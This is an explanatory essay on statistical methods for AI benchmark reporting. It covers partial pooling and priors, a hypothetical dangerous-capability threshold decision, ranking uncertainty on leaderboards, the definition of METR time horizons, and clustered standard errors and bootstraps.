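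A better prior can come from other data. Mertens and colleagues' estimates for ten developers had a standard deviation of 0.36 in log-odds after allowing for compute and release period. An evaluator with three developers and similar predictors could use a half-normal prior with scale 0.5, which has a median of 0.34 and puts 95% of its probability below 1. This choice assumes the new benchmark is similar to the old one, so the evaluator should also try a wider prior.

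An analyst can also pool several uncertain standard deviations. Gelman analysed an agricultural-style experiment with nine sources of variation, most with only four degrees of freedom and one with a single degree. With separate flat priors, the intervals for the standard deviations included some extremely high values. He then gave all nine standard deviations a common half-Cauchy prior and estimated its scale from the data. Most of the central estimates stayed about the same, but the upper ends of the intervals came down sharply. An evaluator with nine benchmarks and two scaffolds on each could pool the nine scaffold standard deviations in the same way, if they have no reason to expect scaffolds to matter more on one benchmark than on another.

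Sometimes the evaluator doesn't need τ for a wider population. Gelman distinguishes τ from the standard deviation of the groups in the data, which is easier to estimate. If five developers each have thousands of answers, the evaluator can estimate quite precisely how much those five differ, even though the standard deviation for developers in general could be nearly three times as large. Treating a handful of developers as fixed effects is a good choice when the question is about those developers and each has plenty of data.

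With two or three groups and no outside information, the evaluator should not generalise beyond those groups. For example, a report can give a model's score with each of two named scaffolds and the difference between them, and leave out any estimate of how much scaffolds matter in general.

### Why pool a handful of groups at all?

Stein's theorem guarantees an improvement only with three or more groups. Gelman accepts that not shrinking is reasonable with one or two, because they provide so little information about τ, but he finds it awkward that a flat prior rules out shrinkage whatever the data are. A weakly informative prior lets the data influence the amount of pooling as far as they can, even with so few groups. No pooling and complete pooling amount to assuming that τ is infinite or zero, which an evaluator rarely believes.

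A rough value of τ is often good enough. Suppose that τ and the standard error s are both 0.10 and that the mean is known. The expected squared error for a group is 0.0100 with no pooling, 0.0100 with complete pooling and 0.0050 with the right weight. If the evaluator's guess at τ is half or double the true value, the error is 0.0068, so partial pooling still achieves nearly two thirds of the possible reduction.

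The two kinds of mistake are not equally dangerous, though. Shrinkage based on a guess g has a smaller expected error than no pooling whenever

τ² < 2g² + s².

A guess for τ that is too high always meets this condition and loses only part of the gain from pooling, but one that is too low can fail it. If τ is 0.20 and s is 0.10, the error is 0.0100 without pooling. Pooling with a guess of 0.40 lowers the error to 0.0090, while pooling with a guess of 0.10 raises it to 0.0125.

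With few groups, error in the estimated mean makes strong pooling even riskier. An evaluator with little information about τ should therefore prefer a prior that is too wide to one that is too narrow.

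## When is a pooled estimate the wrong number to report?

A partially pooled score predicts how an AI model would do on many more tasks, based partly on other models' results. Readers often take a published score as a record of what the model did in a test, so even a good prediction can mislead them. It can also be the wrong number for ranking models or for deciding whether one is dangerous.

### Marked down for a developer's earlier models

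Suppose two new AI models each answer 30 of 50 questions correctly. The first model's developer has averaged 40% with its earlier models, and the second's has averaged 60%. If a developer's models typically differ from its average by τ = 0.10, each model's own score gets a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0048) = 0.68. The pooled estimates are then 54% and 60%, even though the two models had identical results.

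This is defensible as a forecast. If the assumptions hold, the first model was probably luckier, and a customer choosing between them should prefer the second. But lower total error doesn't guarantee lower error for each model, and the first developer can fairly object that nobody lowers a student's exam mark because an older sibling did badly. The pooled score can also change when the AI model hasn't. If the first developer's later releases raise its average to 50%, the old model's estimate rises to 57%.

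The problem shrinks as the test gets longer. With 120 correct answers out of 200, the two estimates would be 58% and 60%.

Unequal testing can also make rankings unfair. *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* (2025) notes that shrinkage makes noisily measured units less likely to rank highly than they would be on their raw scores. A model with few test results will therefore rarely top a pooled leaderboard. Raw scores have the opposite fault, because luck pushes the least-tested models to both the top and the bottom. Giving every model the same questions removes both effects, provided the evaluator also pools all the models towards one common mean.

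The raw score is the better main score to report for a prize, a contract or a public record of a test. Someone who wants to predict performance should use the pooled estimate, with a label naming the other models whose scores were used to calculate it.

### Six dangerous tasks out of ten

The stakes are higher when a score triggers a safety decision. In a hypothetical example, a new AI model succeeds on 6 of 10 tasks that test a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a computer network. Its predecessors averaged 20%, with τ = 0.10. The developer has promised extra safeguards for any model whose true success rate is above 50%.

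The sampling variance, calculated from the common mean, is 0.2 × 0.8/10 = 0.016. The weight on the new model's own score is 0.01/0.026 = 0.385, and the pooled estimate is

0.20 + 0.385 × 0.40 = 0.35.

The raw score of 60% is above the threshold, but the pooled estimate is not. The beta-binomial model, which suits such small counts better, gives an estimate of 36% and an 8% chance that the true rate is above 50%.

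Whether 8% is low enough depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Ginestet, Best and Richardson (2011), in *Classification Loss Function for Parameter Ensembles in Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, study how to sort groups into those above and below a threshold. If a false alarm has weight p and a missed case has weight 1 − p, they prove that the best estimate to compare with the threshold is the (1 − p) quantile of the posterior distribution. With equal weights, this is the median. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, p is 0.05 and the evaluator should use the 95th percentile. Here the 95th percentile is 52%, so the developer should add the safeguards.

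The break-even point for this model is a cost ratio of about 12. It falls quickly if τ is larger.

| Assumption about the new model | Pooled estimate | Chance that the true rate is above 50% | Add safeguards if one missed danger costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.10 | 36% | 8% | 12 false alarms |
| τ = 0.15 | 45% | 34% | 2 false alarms |
| τ = 0.20 | 51% | 52% | 0.9 false alarms |
| τ = 0.10, with a 10% chance of a break with its predecessors | 44% | 30% | 2.4 false alarms |

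The last row allows for a new training method that makes the older models irrelevant, in which case every success rate is equally likely before testing. Six passes raise the probability of such a break from 10% to 34%. The statistical model with τ = 0.10 gave only a 3% chance of six or more passes, so the result is some evidence that the new model doesn't belong with the old ones. If the predecessors had been improving steadily, the evaluator should pool towards the trend rather than towards 20%.

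The worst policy is to compare the pooled estimate with the 50% threshold. With ten tasks and τ = 0.10, the estimate exceeds 50% only if the model passes all ten. Even if every assumption behind the pooling holds, this policy would flag about 0.3% of the models whose true rate is above 50%.

Acting on the raw score would catch about half of them. But under the same assumptions, about eight of every nine alarms would be false. This is the best argument for using the predecessors' results. The evaluator can use those results through the posterior probability and the cost ratio, or run more tasks. If the model went on to pass 30 of 50 tasks, the pooled estimate would be 51% even with τ = 0.10.

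### A limit on how far a score may move

Efron and Morris's cap on shrinkage is a simpler way to protect unusual groups. With the version that keeps 80% of the expected gain, no estimate in their baseball data moves more than 0.68 standard errors from the player's own average. Without the cap, Clemente's estimate moved 1.56 standard errors. The cap changed the estimates for only five of the 18 players, the top three and the bottom two.

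On these data, a looser cap that keeps 90% of the expected gain reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.9, compared with 3.5 for the uncapped rule and 3.0 for the tighter cap. With only 18 players, this ordering could easily be luck.

The cap addresses the fairness complaint well because an evaluator can announce in advance that no published score will differ from the model's own result by more than a fixed amount, whatever its developer's earlier models did. It is less suitable for safety decisions because it ignores the harm a wrong decision could do. In the dangerous-capability example, a cap of 0.68 standard errors gives 0.60 − 0.68 × 0.126 = 0.51, just above the threshold. With the textbook standard error of 0.155, computed from the model's own score, it gives 0.495, just below.

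### The best estimates are not the best ranking or spread

Pooled estimates are less spread out than the true rates they estimate. Suppose the true pass rates of 100 task families have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and each raw score has a standard error of 0.10. About two families have a true rate above 0.80. Noise raises the standard deviation of the raw scores to 0.14, so about eight of them are above 0.80. Pooling halves each score's distance from the mean, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.07, so usually no pooled estimate is above 0.80. Anyone who plots the pooled estimates will conclude that the AI model is more consistent across families than it is.

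A partial remedy is to shrink less by using √w in place of w. In this example, each score then moves 29% of the way to the mean instead of 50%, and the estimates have the right standard deviation. The expected squared error per family is 0.0059, compared with 0.0050 for the pooled estimates and 0.0100 for the raw scores, so correcting the spread loses fairly little accuracy.

Ranking needs a different calculation. With a Bayesian multilevel model, an evaluator can

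1. draw one set of true values for all the AI models from the posterior distribution,
2. rank the models in that draw,
3. repeat this a few thousand times, and
4. sort the models by their average rank.

In *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006) show that ranking units from posterior draws minimises the expected squared error of the ranks. They simulated 200 units, some measured with 100 times the error variance of others. Sorting by raw score gave 23% more error than ranking from posterior draws. Sorting by pooled estimate, the usual shortcut, gave less than 1% more, but the excess rose to 5% when they converted the quantities to an exponential scale before averaging. Ranks from posterior draws are the same on every scale, which helps when the statistical model works in log-odds and the report gives percentages.

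The best ranking also depends on its purpose. Suppose one AI model has an estimate of 70% with a posterior standard deviation of 2 points, and another has 68% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The first is probably better. But an auditor looking for models that exceed 80% should examine the second one first, because it has a 12% chance of doing so and the first has almost none. For this purpose, Lin and colleagues recommend sorting by the probability of exceeding the cut-off.

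Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models*, proposed a single set of estimates that does reasonably well for individual values, ranks and spread. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) describes how to compute such estimates when comparing trial sites. The analyst draws 5,000 values for each site, combines all the draws, and takes as many evenly spaced quantiles as there are sites. Each site then gets the quantile that matches its expected rank. The software Lockwood documents in *triple_goal* returns these estimates alongside the ordinary posterior means. Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006) note in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models* that no single set can be the best for all three purposes, but they argue that one set that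 does well on all of them is easier to communicate and more credible.

Even the best possible ranking can be poor. Lin and colleagues ranked 3,173 US dialysis centres by how far their deaths in 1998 exceeded the expected number. Some centres ranked in the worst 10% had only a 45% probability of truly being in the worst 20%. With four years of data, this rose to 57%.

A leaderboard should therefore show a range of ranks for each model. One way to get this range without pooling is to count how many models are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) did this in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* for 15 AI models on 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark, with 100 wordings of the prompt. They first analyzed performance on this particular test, counting every answer as a separate observation, and the models were clearly distinguishable.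 When they treated the subjects as a sample from a wider population, so that the analysis applied to other subjects like these, the ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth from the top.

Bootstrap rank intervals, which come from resampling the data and ranking the models each time, work badly when models are equally good. In simulations with ties, Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) that bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, while intervals from pairwise tests did so 98% of the time. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also builds its rank ranges from pairwise comparisons, and treats the order of two models as resolved only if the confidence interval for their difference excludes zero.

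### A typical task or a random one?

Any success rate from a multilevel model in log-odds, such as the 80% in an 80% time horizon, can describe a task of typical difficulty or a randomly chosen one. A user with a random task needs the second rate. If difficulty has a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, an AI model with an 80% chance on a typical task succeeds on only about 71% of random ones. Hard tasks lower the average more than easy tasks raise it, because no success rate can exceed 100%. The two rates are equal at 50%.

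For METR's time horizons, the difference can be very large. The LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, from early 2026, estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than others of its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. It also estimated that the 80% horizon is roughly ten times as long for typical tasks as for random ones. The gap was even wider for one recent AI model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, whose 80% horizon was about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones. METR's own figure was 42 minutes.

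The METR staff who objected in the comments regard their figure as a horizon for random tasks. One of them expected that removing the errors in the human times would raise it to the true horizon for random tasks, and that also removing the differences in difficulty would raise it further, to the horizon for typical tasks. METR wants to make only the first correction. On this account, 42 minutes is too low for random tasks, whereas the reanalysis implies that it is about eight times too high.

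The staff have the better argument about the direction of the error. The reanalysis treats the human times as exact, so errors in them count as differences in difficulty, which lowers its horizon for random tasks. According to a statistician who works with METR, people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the other lengths were estimates. But nobody in the exchange measured how much of the scatter comes from such errors, so the true figure for random tasks remains uncertain.

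The definition matters less for forecasts than for a claim about current ability. It changes the 80% horizon more than tenfold, but changes the date when that horizon is forecast to reach one month by 11 to 20 months. If ability continues along a straight line, in the reanalysis the 80% horizon is forecast to reach one month in February 2029 for typical tasks and October 2030 for random ones. If progress accelerates, the dates are February 2028 and January 2029.

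### Reporting without pooling

The simplest alternative is to publish the raw score with an error bar that allows for related questions. Miller's clustered standard error is a good starting point. Apart from a negligible correction, it is

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²),

where s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c, s̄ is the overall average and n is the number of questions. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If they tend to have the same sign, the sums are large and the standard error grows.

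In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering by passage tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On RACE-H, with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, clustering raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51 points. The software library *evalci* (2026) implements clustered standard errors for evaluation data.

The formula assumes many independent clusters. It doesn't change the score, so it can't correct a lucky result. It is also unsuitable for the ten dangerous tasks, for the same reason as the ordinary formula. Small tests like this are not rare. For example, a tool-use benchmark that Bowyer and colleagues analysed has only 20 questions.

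A bootstrap is more flexible because it works for any quantity the evaluator can recalculate. METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap for each AI model. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the success curve to the result. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimated time horizons form the interval. This method assumes that the families in the suite are a fair sample of the ones that matter, but not that they follow a bell curve.

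Resampling at every level also makes the intervals slightly too wide, because the differences between families already include some of the random variation within them. With five tasks per family and half of the total variance between families, resampling tasks as well as families widens the interval by about 6%. That is small compared with the factor of two in each direction that METR usually reports.

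A January note from METR (2026) explains what the interval around a model's time horizon means. For one Claude model, the lower limit was 1 hour 49 minutes, meaning that the code's estimate would fall below that 2.5% of the time, when it happened to draw harder tasks. The note's author had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Error bars for a comparison between two models are somewhat narrower, but separate intervals for each model don't show this. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore draw the same tasks for both and calculate the difference for each draw.

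Separate fixed estimates for each developer, scaffold or task family go furthest in keeping groups apart, because they involve no pooling at all.

| Method | Main assumption | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score with clustered standard error | Many independent clusters | How much might this average change with other clusters of questions? |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | The families tested represent the families of interest | How much might a horizon or another calculated result change with other tasks? |
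| Separate fixed estimates | None about how groups resemble one another | How did each of these named groups do? |
| Partial pooling | Conditional exchangeability and a shape for the shared distribution | How will this group, or a new one, probably do on further tasks? |

The first three methods don't use the older models' results, so with ten tasks they give a very wide interval. Partial pooling narrows it, but only to the extent that the older models' results predict the new model's.

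### What to print side by side

A report on the dangerous-capability test could give these figures together.

| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw result | 6 of 10 tasks (60%) |
| 95% interval from this model's results alone | 31% to 83% |
| Pooled estimate, with 95% interval | 36% (19% to 55%) |
| Pooling target, τ and weight on the model's own score | 20%, 0.10 and 0.40 |
| Chance that the true rate is above 50%, with pooling | 8% (34% if τ is 0.15, 52% if τ is 0.20) |
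| Chance that the true rate is above 50%, from this model's results alone | 73% |

The fourth row shows how much the older models contributed, for readers who doubt that those models are relevant. For larger tests, the report should also give the number of clusters beside the number of questions, as Miller suggests. Leaderboards should give a range of ranks for each model, and any success rate or time horizon from a multilevel model should be labeled as applying to either a typical task or a randomly chosen one.

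When the raw and pooled figures fall on opposite sides of a threshold, the report should also give the ratio of the harm from a missed danger to the harm from a false alarm at which the decision changes. That ratio is 12 in this example, so the people responsible for the safeguards can judge whether a missed danger would be more than 12 times as bad.
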